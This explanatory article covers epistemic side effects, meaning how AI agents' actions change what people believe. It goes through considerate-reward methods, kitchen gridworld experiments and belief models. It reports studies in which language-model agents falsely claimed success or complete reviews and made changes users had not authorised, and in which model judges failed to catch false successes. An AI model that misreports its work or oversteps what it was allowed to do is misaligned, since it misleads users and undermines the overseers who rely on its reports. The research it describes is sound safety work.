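# Modelling how an AI agent's actions change what people believe

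## How an agent's actions change what people believe

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and many of those actions change what people know or believe, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a household robot cooks a meal while its owner is out. It takes the plates from the right-hand cupboard, finishes cooking, and puts the plates away in the corner cupboard because that takes fewer steps. The robot breaks nothing, but the owner comes home still believing that the plates are in the right-hand cupboard, and she opens the wrong door. The robot's objective covers only the meal, so it includes no penalty for her mistake.

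A wasted minute in a kitchen is a small harm, but the same thing can happen with a bank account, a patient's records or a report on whether software is safe to release, where the harm can be greater. Researchers in AI safety and neighbouring fields therefore try to describe people's beliefs precisely enough for an agent to predict how its behaviour will change them and take that into account before acting.

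### From broken vases to outdated beliefs

The idea grew out of an older problem about physical damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going around it takes longer and breaking it carries no penalty. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes and that its stated objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged the world to suit some of their preferences, and disrupting it tends to make it suit them less.

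Early work dealt mostly with physical side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the vase example into a small computer test, in which an agent earns reward for reaching a goal tile but a box blocks the way. The agent can take a short path that pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from, or a longer path that keeps the push reversible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collected everyday cases, including a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and soaks pedestrians.

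In 2022 Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, extended the idea of side effects to knowledge and beliefs in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*. They gave a fuller account in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). They define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of some agent, human or machine. An epistemic side effect is one that the actor's objective does not explicitly specify. Their definition is informal, and they leave open what exactly counts as an explicit specification. It is broad enough that, on their 2022 account, it includes even deception by an AI system, unless deceiving people was the system's objective.

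Klassen and colleagues distinguish knowledge from belief only by requiring that knowledge be true. (Philosophers usually require more, such as justification, which Klassen and colleagues set aside.) An agent can therefore remove someone's knowledge without changing any of their beliefs. When the robot moves the plates while their owner is across town, she still believes they are where they were at breakfast. She knew where they were then, but she no longer does, because her belief has become false.

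A designer cannot fix this by penalising any difference between the owner's beliefs before and after the cooking, because her beliefs do not change and the robot receives no penalty. A reward for keeping her beliefs stable fails for the same reason, and Klassen and colleagues caution against relying on such a reward when the world itself is changing.

If everyone could see everything, epistemic side effects would be trivial. When a vase broke, everyone would immediately know. Even a robot acting alone can have epistemic side effects if it sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder loses track of where they landed. But the most important cases involve at least two parties, one of whom cannot see everything the other does.

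### The basic terms

Klassen and colleagues point out that commonly used reward functions do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Stating this exactly requires a few terms from decision theory.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent and its environment taking turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before choosing again. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In the simplest version, the Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state of the environment directly. An MDP consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number that scores what happens at each step. The state has to contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. For the cooking robot,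 the state would list where the robot stands, where the plates are and whether the oven is on, and the reward might be −1 for every action, so that cooking in fewer actions gives a higher total reward.

The total reward that an agent collects is its return. Where a task has no natural end the sum could grow without limit, so, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, one discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1:

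$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent finds, from experience, a policy with a high expected return.

The owner, by contrast, wasn't there and cannot see through cupboard doors. Her situation is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the decision maker receives only observations that depend on the state. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. Someone in a POMDP has to act on a belief state, often written as a probability for each way the world might be, such as 0.95 that the plates are in the right-hand cupboard and 0.05 that they are anywhere else. Her belief dynamics are the rule by which those probabilities change as she sees, hears or forgets things.

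The standard reward depends on the state of the environment and the action, but not on the owner's belief state. Two policies that cook equally fast therefore earn the same return, even if one of them leaves her with a false belief. If the misleading policy saves a single step, it earns more, and reinforcement learning will favour it.

Nobody picks the best option every time, so researchers often model a person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with a fixed degree of noise. She picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the return she can expect from $a$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose the right-hand cupboard is worth −3 to her and the corner cupboard −5. With $\beta = 1$ she tries the right-hand one first about 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ she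 is equally likely to try either first. This noise is different from a false belief, which would lead even a careful person to open the wrong door every time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what human judges prefer. Typically, the judges compare pairs of outputs, the developers fit a second model to predict the verdicts, and its predictions serve as the reward. The objective therefore depends on the judges' beliefs about what they are judging.

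### Telling, showing and changing things unseen

An agent can change what a person believes by telling her something, by doing something she sees, or by changing something out of her sight. Klassen and colleagues list these as ways of creating false beliefs, though each can have other results.

The most recent data concern what agents tell people. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyses 9,876 recorded conversations in which language-model agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In one example, the agent reports a refund of $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. The agents failed at their task in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those (36% of the failures, or about 6% of all conversations) the closing message falsely claimed success. The share was close to half of all failures for the airline and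 the shop, but 3% for the telecom company, where the customer's side could check the facts independently. Checking is a plausible reason for the gap, but, as Advani acknowledges, a single setting of that kind cannot establish it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models collections of files to review, each collection small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as touched. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. The researchers designed their five scenarios to demand thoroughness, and warn against applying these rates to agents' work in general.

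The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%. Although the honest agents missed more, readers of their reports know that defects may remain and can look for them, whereas the false reports give readers no reason to look.

Both studies measured how often agents sent misleading messages, but neither showed its reports to real users, so the figures don't show how often anyone would have believed those messages.

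An agent can also mislead people without saying anything. *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023), a talk about the Toronto work, gives the example of a person who picks up her car keys. An onlooker infers that she is going out in the car. If she was only tidying the hall table, the inference is false, though she did nothing to encourage it. People can draw such inferences about machines too. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention cars that swerve left and right several times to determine their position in the lane, which can startle the driver or cause panic, presumably because it looks like a loss of control.

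Changes in office software can go unseen, as the moved plates did. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent then cancels the whole series too. Unless somebody tells the user, they will go on expecting next week's meeting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and counted every change that the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the test counted any change as unauthorised if the agent made it before asking what the user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The scoring ignored what the agents told their users. Some agents may have reported their changes, so an unauthorised change may not always have left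 the user with an outdated belief.

An agent's action can leave a person with a false belief, which is the familiar result. If someone eats the chocolate cake you were saving in the fridge, you still expect to have it after dinner. An action can also leave a person ignorant, as when someone changes your password and you no longer know how to get into your account. In that case, you may have a false belief first, because you think the old password works until you try to log in. After that, you no longer believe it works, but you still don't know the new one.

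A true belief can also do harm. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. Both beliefs are false, because the mall is open and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and catches the disease. The harm comes from combining a new true belief with an old false one, and an assistant that checked only the accuracy of its own statements would not foresee it. True beliefs can harm third parties too, for instance by spoiling a surprise party. Some false beliefs seem harmless or even kind (parents tell their children about the tooth fairy), and researchers disagree about which belief changes an agent should avoid.

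### Why beliefs matter to safety

McIlraith argues that changes to people's beliefs are harder to predict and detect than physical side effects, because people can observe physical side effects and respond to them, but nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. The owner of a broken vase can see the damage, but a person with a false belief can't point it out, because it feels to them like any other belief.

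The harm also tends to come later, through the person's own actions. McIlraith imagines a driver whose companion tells her to turn right. The driver assumes that the companion has checked for cyclists, turns, and kills one, although the companion said nothing false. As extreme cases, Klassen and colleagues mention occasions when false beliefs nearly caused the use of nuclear weapons, with no AI involved.

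Beliefs are especially important in AI safety because a supervisor approves, corrects or stops an agent according to what she believes it has done. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes an agent that books a flight and, to get a better deal, also signs the user up for a credit card. One remedy it discusses is for the agent to summarise any significant changes it has made and, in some cases, to warn the user beforehand. The summary would help if it were accurate, but it relies on the agent's own account of its work, which Smyth and colleagues found unreliable.

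Using another language model as the supervisor does not solve this problem. Advani had five models judge whether the customer-service agents had done their job, using several prompts and, in one condition, the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 at identifying the false successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83, so the transcripts did contain usable signs that the judges misread.

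Agents may also come to affect many people's beliefs at once. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) considers autonomous agents that reorganise stores of knowledge and so influence what stays accessible and legible to humans over time. This is a projection about deeply integrated systems, but people would not see such a change happen, and no single user could discover it with a simple check.

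Klassen and colleagues argue that because beliefs are hard to observe, negative epistemic side effects "may be more perilous" than physical ones, and harder to avoid or repair. Their experiments, in a simulated kitchen with a simulated human, test a way of avoiding some of these effects but do not compare the two kinds of harm. The argument is strong on detection but weaker on repair, because some false beliefs are easier to correct than physical damage. A note on the cupboard door would have corrected the owner's belief about her plates in seconds, while a broken vase cannot be restored. The danger of a false belief depends a good deal on whether anyone notices it before she acts on it, and a robot that does not represent her beliefs has no reason to leave the note.

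## Protecting people from harmful belief changes without modelling their beliefs

A robot can have a reason to avoid misleading its owner without storing any description of her beliefs, as long as its reward depends on how well she does afterwards. If it moves the plates and she goes to the wrong cupboard, she takes longer to lay the table. A robot whose reward includes her expected return gets less reward as a result. Klassen and colleagues built their method on this idea and tested it in a simulated kitchen much like the one in the plates example.

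### Rewarding the robot for how the next person fares

The method extends earlier work on physical side effects. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) imagine a kitchen that several students share and a robot uses first. When the robot's task ends, it receives an extra reward proportional to the return the next user can expect, given how the robot left the kitchen. Only the robot learns. The next user follows a fixed policy, because the researchers assume that a robot cannot compel people to cooperate and has to plan around what they will do anyway.

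The value of a state $s$ to a person, written $V(s)$, is the return she can expect when she starts from it. The robot may not know what she wants, so it uses several possible value functions and a probability for each. In the simplest version, the extra reward is their probability-weighted average.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) had already rewarded an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only tasks the agent itself might have to do. This matters when the next user is unlike the robot. In one test from *Be Considerate*, cooking contaminates the kitchen with peanut, and the next cook is allergic to it. A robot that considers only its own future tasks takes one step to clean, which would be enough for itself but leaves her unable to cook. The considerate robot takes two steps to disinfect. In another test, a tall robot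 that expects to come back itself puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

Two numbers, called caring coefficients, set the balance: $\alpha_1$ weights the robot's own reward and $\alpha_2$ weights the other person's prospects. In a small simulated world where agents build boxes, raising $\alpha_2$ helps only up to a point. A robot with $\alpha_2 = 0$ leaves without returning the only key to the factory, so the next agent can't build anything. With a slightly higher $\alpha_2$, it returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own reward little or not at all and helps the next agent a great deal. If $\alpha_2$ rises much further, the robot starts hauling materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two goes down.

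### Why the person's history matters

$V(s)$ was enough in these experiments because the researchers treated every agent as seeing the whole environment, but it is not enough for someone in a POMDP. Suppose the plates are in the corner cupboard. If the owner watched the robot put them there, she walks straight to them, but if she was across town, she tries the right-hand cupboard first. The kitchen is in the same state either way, but her expected return differs, so the state has no single value to her.

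It might seem that one could average over everything she may have seen. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show why this fails in general, in a paper about training agents in simulators. A history $h$ is a sequence of past actions and observations. To find the probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$, one has to sum over her possible histories:

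$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s)\,\pi(a; h)$$

The last term, $\pi(a; h)$, is the probability that her policy picks $a$ after history $h$, and it causes no difficulty. But $\Pr(h \mid s)$, the probability that $h$ came before $s$, is not defined in general, so $V(s)$ isn't either. This is because the state doesn't include the time step, so the sum has to cover histories of every length, whereas the model defines probabilities only for histories up to a particular time step. A separate value function for each time step would be well defined, though probably harder to learn. In the special cases where a single $V(s)$ exists, it is still generally a biased estimate for someone with a particular history.

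Klassen and colleagues use $V(h, s)$, a function also found in Baisero and Amato's work. It gives the return a person can expect when her history is $h$ and the world is in state $s$. The function takes both because her history determines what she will do and the state determines what will happen when she does it.

The robot's new reward is then

$$r'(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}[V(h, s_{t+1})] & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

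Until the last step, the robot receives its ordinary reward $r$, multiplied by $\alpha_1$. At the last step it also receives the human's expected return, averaged over the distribution $P$ of value functions she might have, discounted by $\gamma$ and multiplied by $\alpha_2$. The reward depends on the whole sequence of states and actions because the robot has to infer her observations $h$ from it. If she observed nothing, $h$ is the empty history $\langle\rangle$ and the last transition is enough to compute the reward.

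In the kitchen, every action gives the human a reward of −1, so her expected return is negative. The robot's "bonus" is therefore a penalty, which is smaller the better the robot leaves things for her. A robot that never finishes avoids this penalty. For the fully observed version with averaged values, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy will still finish if there is no discounting, every step gives the robot a negative reward and at least one policy reaches the end. Continuing forever would then add up to an infinite penalty. Discounting removes this guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless series of steps at −1 each adds up to only −10, which could be better for the robot than finishing and taking the penalty for leaving the human badly off.

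The reward also encourages favours, such as preheating an oven for the next cook. If a designer wants the robot only to avoid harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing the averaged term with

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}[V(h, s_{t+1})],\ \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}[V(\langle\rangle, s_0)]\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the robot started. The robot now loses reward if it leaves the human worse off than she would have been at the start, but gains nothing extra if it leaves her better off. (Krakovna and colleagues, from whom the idea comes, used a more elaborate comparison with a default course of action.) A robot that corrected a mistake she had made before it arrived would therefore earn nothing for doing so.

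*Be Considerate* applies the minimum differently. It takes the lower value separately for each possible value function, then averages the results. In its example, six agents want to play with a doll, and each comes in by its own entrance. With the ordinary average, the robot leaves the doll near the majority. With the separate minimums, the robot leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six. The later formula compares two averages, so if a move helped five agents and hurt one, the average might rise and the robot would receive no penalty for the harm.

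### The five kitchen experiments

The test kitchen is a small grid with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot prepares a meal and leaves before the human comes in. The robot sees everything, but the human did not see what the robot did and cannot see inside closed cupboards. Klassen and colleagues compare their method with two others. In one, the robot has only its original reward. In the other, it has the augmented reward but assumes that the human sees everything.

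Experiments A, B and C start with cooking utensils in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and may leave each in either cupboard. The human wants one or the other, and the robot considers them equally likely. She looks first where the item was originally.

With the original reward, the robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is fastest. In A, the human wants the dishes, looks in the right-hand cupboard, and loses 7 by having to search again. In B, she wants the utensils, which are still in the corner, so she loses nothing. In C, she wants the dishes but never checks a second cupboard, so she can't complete her task, which the researchers record as −∞.

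The robot that assumes she sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, which a person who knew the new arrangement could reach in fewer steps. This leaves her worse off by 1 in B. She is no worse off in C, but only because she happens to want the dishes. If she had wanted the utensils, she would have looked in the corner and given up.

With the new method, the robot returns each item to its original cupboard, at a cost of 4 to itself.

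In D, the floor is wet, but the human can't see that directly. A "Wet Floor" sign stands in the middle of the kitchen and falls if the robot goes over it. Without the sign, she slips and loses 10. The new method leads the robot around the sign, for a penalty of 2. The robot that assumes the human sees everything knocks the sign over, because it expects her to see the water herself.

In E the human needs only the fridge. The right-hand cupboard contains expired food that she doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, she sees the food without realising it has expired, and loses 3 on the detour and another 5 by getting sick. Only the robot trained with the new method takes the extra step of closing the door.

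The table shows the human's additional reward in each experiment, with the robot's own cost under the new method in the last row.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Augmented, assuming the human sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| Method of Klassen and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Robot's own cost under that method* | −4 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

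The first two experiments show how the robot weighs the human's penalty against its own. Both use $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 4.01$, with no discounting. If the robot leaves everything in the corner, the human's penalty is 7 if she wants the dishes and 0 if she wants the utensils, an average of 3.5. Multiplied by $\alpha_2$, that is about 14. The robot's penalty for putting things back is only 4, so it puts them back.

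This result depends on the weight. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the value in the peanut and salt tests of *Be Considerate*, the human's average loss would count as 3.5, so returning everything would no longer be worth a loss of 4 to the robot. The odd figure of 4.01 may come from a similar calculation. The human loses 0.5 on average if the robot leaves everything in the right-hand cupboard. If returning the utensils to the corner takes the robot two more steps than leaving everything in that cupboard, it is worthwhile only when $0.5\,\alpha_2 > 2$, or $\alpha_2 > 4$.

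### What the zeros depend on

Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand, calculated the values that followed from them and gave these to the robot, which makes the row of zeros less impressive. A policy of looking first in the right-hand cupboard already contains the belief that the dishes are there, so the designers represented this belief even though the robot did not. The experiments show that the reward produces considerate behaviour when the robot has suitable value functions, but not whether a robot could find such functions for itself.

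In C the robot wrongly modelled the human as someone who would check the second cupboard. She wasn't harmed, because returning the dishes suits both the modelled person and the real one. This is mildly encouraging, as putting things back where people expect them is probably a good policy for many kinds of people. But a robot that underestimates how badly someone will cope with a false belief will also underestimate how much effort to spend on preventing it. In C the robot compared 4 with about 14, when the true loss was unlimited.

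The Toronto researchers have suggested two ways to obtain the value functions. In their 2022 paper, they proposed that the robot simulate the human by sampling reward functions she might have, using reinforcement learning to find a policy for each, and estimating the resulting values. This assumes that she and the robot have equivalent actions and that the robot knows what she can observe. The simulated people would also tend to search sensibly, so they might not include someone like the human in C. In their 2023 paper, the researchers suggested inferring the reward functions from her behaviour instead, and noted that the robot needs only the average of the value functions, which could make the job easier. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the distribution is inaccurate, the robot may fail to accommodate people or may harm them.

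The experiments also leave out the case that made $V(h, s)$ necessary. The human never observes anything the robot does, so her history is always empty when her turn begins. She therefore can't draw a false conclusion from watching the robot, as the onlooker did after seeing someone pick up her car keys. To handle that case, the robot would have to work out what the human saw and how it would affect her policy.

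The robot's task is also easier because it has a perfect view of the kitchen, so it always knows where the plates are and whether the sign has fallen. A real robot might not notice that it had knocked the sign over. Klassen and colleagues credit Saisubramanian and colleagues with identifying this problem.

A more basic limitation is that the method counts false beliefs only when they lower the human's return. If the robot moves the plates on an evening when the owner is sure to eat out, she has a false belief about where they are, but the robot loses nothing because the calculation covers only what she does next. The method also has difficulty with tasks where the human only wants to know something, such as where an object is.

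Experiment E shows that the reward can favour keeping someone uninformed. The robot closes the cupboard, and the human leaves without learning that there is food in it. She scores 0, but the expired food is still there for her to find another day. Throwing it out or telling her about it would seem more helpful, but neither could improve her score for this visit, since she needs only the fridge. Closing a cupboard door is harmless enough, but the same reward would favour hiding information whenever the robot's model predicts that a person would use it badly. The 2022 paper describes a similar danger, in which a news app censors bad news to avoid upsetting the reader.

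### Three challenges and the work that followed

Klassen and colleagues set out three challenges for later research. The first is to give the agent an explicit model of people's beliefs, so that it can handle tasks whose goal is knowledge and a designer can penalise false beliefs directly. The second is to decide which epistemic side effects an agent should avoid. Checking whether a side effect lowers return is a workable test for one robot and one human, but real settings involve many people whose aims may conflict, and people find some false beliefs acceptable. The third is to make models of belief psychologically accurate. Formal models often assume that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe, but real people miss inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things. Klassen and colleagues suggest learning such models instead of writing them by hand, perhaps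 by asking a language model what someone would believe in a given situation.

Some later work concerns whose interests the agent should consider, without modelling beliefs. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to the original reward and applies it to groups of people with different values. A designer could give more weight to those with the lowest expected returns, or let the members of each group vote on a shared value function.

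They reuse an example from *Be Considerate* to show how the weight an agent gives a person changes what it does. Alice has a garden on the shortest route to an exit. An agent that gives her no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives her a weight of 1 goes around it. With a weight of 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50 to itself, and Bob then has to take the longer path as well. The paper uses $V(s)$, which depends on the full state, so it does not cover people who see only part of that state.

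Outside the group, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, try to avoid needing information about other people's rewards. Their agent learns from its own experience how valuable different situations are under many randomly generated reward functions, then uses this to judge how its actions affect someone else. The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the basic version with a trapped person, the trained agent rescued the person 99.8% of the time, and it generally avoided smashing vats when nobody was inside.

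This removes one source of handwritten knowledge, but the experiments don't involve false beliefs. The agent judges another person's prospects using value functions it learned while seeing the whole environment. In experiment D, it would probably make the same mistake as the robot that assumed full sight, because an agent that has always been able to see the water has never needed the sign.

*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) represents beliefs explicitly and uses automated planning instead of reinforcement learning. A planner receives a description of the world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Here it also receives preferences about what other agents should believe, and tries to satisfy as many as it can. In the largest test problem, eight agents move around and exchange secrets, and a preference for true beliefs lengthened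 the plan from 7 actions to 32. The plan satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. The most it could have satisfied was 64, because half of the preferences contradicted the other half.

The planner counts a belief as true if it agrees with what the planning agent believes, so a mistaken agent could satisfy the preference by spreading its own mistake. The planner can also be used to create misconceptions, and it found a way to produce 52 when the researchers asked for them in the same problem. The simulated agents are easy to predict because they accept any announcement that doesn't contradict their existing beliefs. The tests did not include beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

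*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a robot that tracks its own beliefs and those of a human partner separately. When these beliefs differ in a way that matters to their work, the robot plans to tell her. In the kitchen, it would tell her where the plates are instead of spending four steps putting things back. It doesn't correct her other false beliefs, so she is still protected only from mistakes that matter for the task.

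## Representing beliefs and how they are updated

A robot has to track both where the plates are and where its owner thinks they are if it is to leave her a useful note about them. Klassen and colleagues gave their robot no explicit description of the person's beliefs, and the first challenge they set other researchers was to supply one. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists already had several ways to represent beliefs, most of which predate the concern about epistemic side effects. These differ in what they can express, so the designer's choice limits which misunderstandings the robot can foresee.

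### Probabilities and Bayes' rule

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), in the journal version of their paper on POMDPs, divide a decision maker into two parts. A state estimator computes a new belief state from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. A policy then picks the next action on the basis of that belief state. The estimator applies Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

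Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when $a$ has led to $s'$. The sum is the probability of $s'$ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

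In their example, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares and can recognise only the third, which is its goal. At first it gives equal probability to the other three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time, and doesn't see the goal. Its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 10%, 16% and 74%, so trying to move east twice without seeing the goal has made the robot fairly sure that it is in square 4.

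A correctly computed belief state contains all the information about the present that the robot could get from its past. The same property could simplify the method of Klassen and colleagues, in which the reward depends on $V(h,s)$ and therefore on everything the person has observed. If her choices depend on the past only through her current beliefs, a robot could track her belief state $b$ and use $V(b,s)$ instead.

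The equation suits a decision maker who knows which action occurred because she chose it herself. The owner is in a different position, since the robot acts and she may not see what it does. She has to consider everything it might have done and weight each possibility by how likely she thinks it is:

$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat T(s,a,s')\,\hat O(s',a,o)$$

The hats mark her assumptions, which may be wrong. The term $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability she assigns to the robot taking action $a$ in state $s$.

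Suppose she is upstairs, 95% sure that the plates are in the right-hand cupboard. She thinks the robot moves things 20% of the time. If it does, she has a 0.9 chance of hearing a cupboard door, and if it doesn't, she has a 0.3 chance, because the robot opens cupboards for other reasons too. She hears a door. The probability of a move is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 0.43$$

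She assumes that if the robot moved the plates, they are not in the right-hand cupboard. They are there now only if they were there before and the robot left them alone, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.57, or about 54%.

If she listens and hears nothing, the probability of a move drops to about 3% and her confidence falls to 92%. If she hears nothing but never considers that the robot might move anything, her confidence stays at 95%. Her belief is then false if the robot has quietly moved the plates.

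### The human's model of the agent

These differences come only from the human's model of the agent, meaning what each owner assumes about how the robot chooses its actions and words. An owner who assumes that the robot never moves anything stays at 95% even after hearing the door, because she attributes the noise to something else. An owner who thinks it moves things half the time drops to 24%. Both hear the same sound as the owner who dropped to 54%, and all three apply Bayes' rule correctly.

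Kaelbling and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the decision maker has a correct model of how the world changes and what she will observe, so her belief state matches the true probabilities. An engineer can make that assumption roughly true for a robot in a mapped corridor. It is a much stronger assumption about a person who lives with a machine she has never inspected, whose policy was learned in training.

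Her model also determines what she learns from silence. Suppose she thinks the robot leaves a note after 95% of its moves, and she finds no note today. If she again starts out 95% sure that the plates are in the right-hand cupboard, and assumes a 20% chance of a move, she ends up 94% sure. If the robot actually leaves notes after only 10% of its moves, she should be 78% sure. The robot has told her nothing false and her reasoning is correct, but she is overconfident because she overestimated how often it leaves notes. People make a similar mistake if they treat a sycophantic chatbot's agreement as independent evidence.

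If a person gives an event a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence will raise it under Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any number is zero.

A wrong model can also make true information harmful. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best return a decision maker can expect is a convex function of her belief state. Free information therefore cannot lower her return on average if her model is correct and she makes the best use of what she learns, though it can on a particular occasion. Bob, who caught a disease after his assistant truthfully told him that the mall was open, had an incorrect model because he thought a visit would be safe.

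### Possible worlds and unnoticed events

A probability for each location of the plates leaves out what the owner thinks the robot believes. Designers can add other minds to the list of states, but epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, includes them from the start. It uses Kripke models, which consist of a set of possible worlds, the facts that hold in each, and an accessibility relation for every person. The relation works like a set of arrows from each world to the worlds she considers possible there. Person $i$ believes a sentence $\varphi$ if it is true in every world her arrows reach:

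$$(M,w) \models B_i\,\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (M,v) \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w\,R_i\,v$$

To find out what the robot believes about the owner's beliefs, one follows the robot's arrows and then hers.

*Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning About Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh and Khemani, 2020) explains that conditions on the arrows separate knowledge from belief. The usual system for knowledge, S5, requires that whatever someone knows is true, and that if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't. S5 cannot describe the owner after a quiet move. The plates aren't in the right-hand cupboard, so she doesn't know that they are, and S5 would require her to know that she doesn't. The system for belief, KD45, requires her beliefs to be consistent but not true, so she can be confidently wrong.

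To describe change, dynamic epistemic logic adds event models. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, builds them up from ordinary planning. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. Arrows between events show what each person thinks may be happening. Combining a Kripke model with an event model gives a new set of worlds $W'$ and new arrows:

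$$W' = \{(w,e) : (M,w)\models \mathrm{pre}(e)\}$$

$$(w,e)\,R'_i\,(w',e') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w\,R_i\,w' \text{ and } e\,R_i\,e'$$

Each new world pairs an old world with an event that could have happened in it. A person considers a new world possible if she considered both the old world and the event possible.

The kitchen example starts with one world, $w$, in which the plates are in the right-hand cupboard and everyone believes they are there. There are two events, *move* and *nothing*. The robot moves the plates to the corner, and its arrow from *move* leads back to *move* because it knows it is moving them. The owner does not suspect this, so her arrow from *move* leads to *nothing*. The actual world is now ($w$, *move*), with the plates in the corner, but the only world she considers possible is ($w$, *nothing*), with the plates still in the right-hand cupboard.

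Her belief is false, as it was in the Bayesian version, but the model now also represents what she and the robot believe about each other's beliefs. The robot correctly believes that she thinks the plates are on the right, but she wrongly believes that it thinks so too. If she went into the kitchen and saw it reach into the corner cupboard for a plate, she would be surprised both that the plates were there and that the robot knew.

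If she watches the move, *move* is the only event that anyone considers possible, and she ends up with a true belief. If she hears a door and wonders, her arrows lead to both events, and afterwards she believes neither that the plates are on the right nor that they have gone. Plain epistemic logic cannot record that she is 54% sure, and would give the same result if she were 1% or 99% sure.

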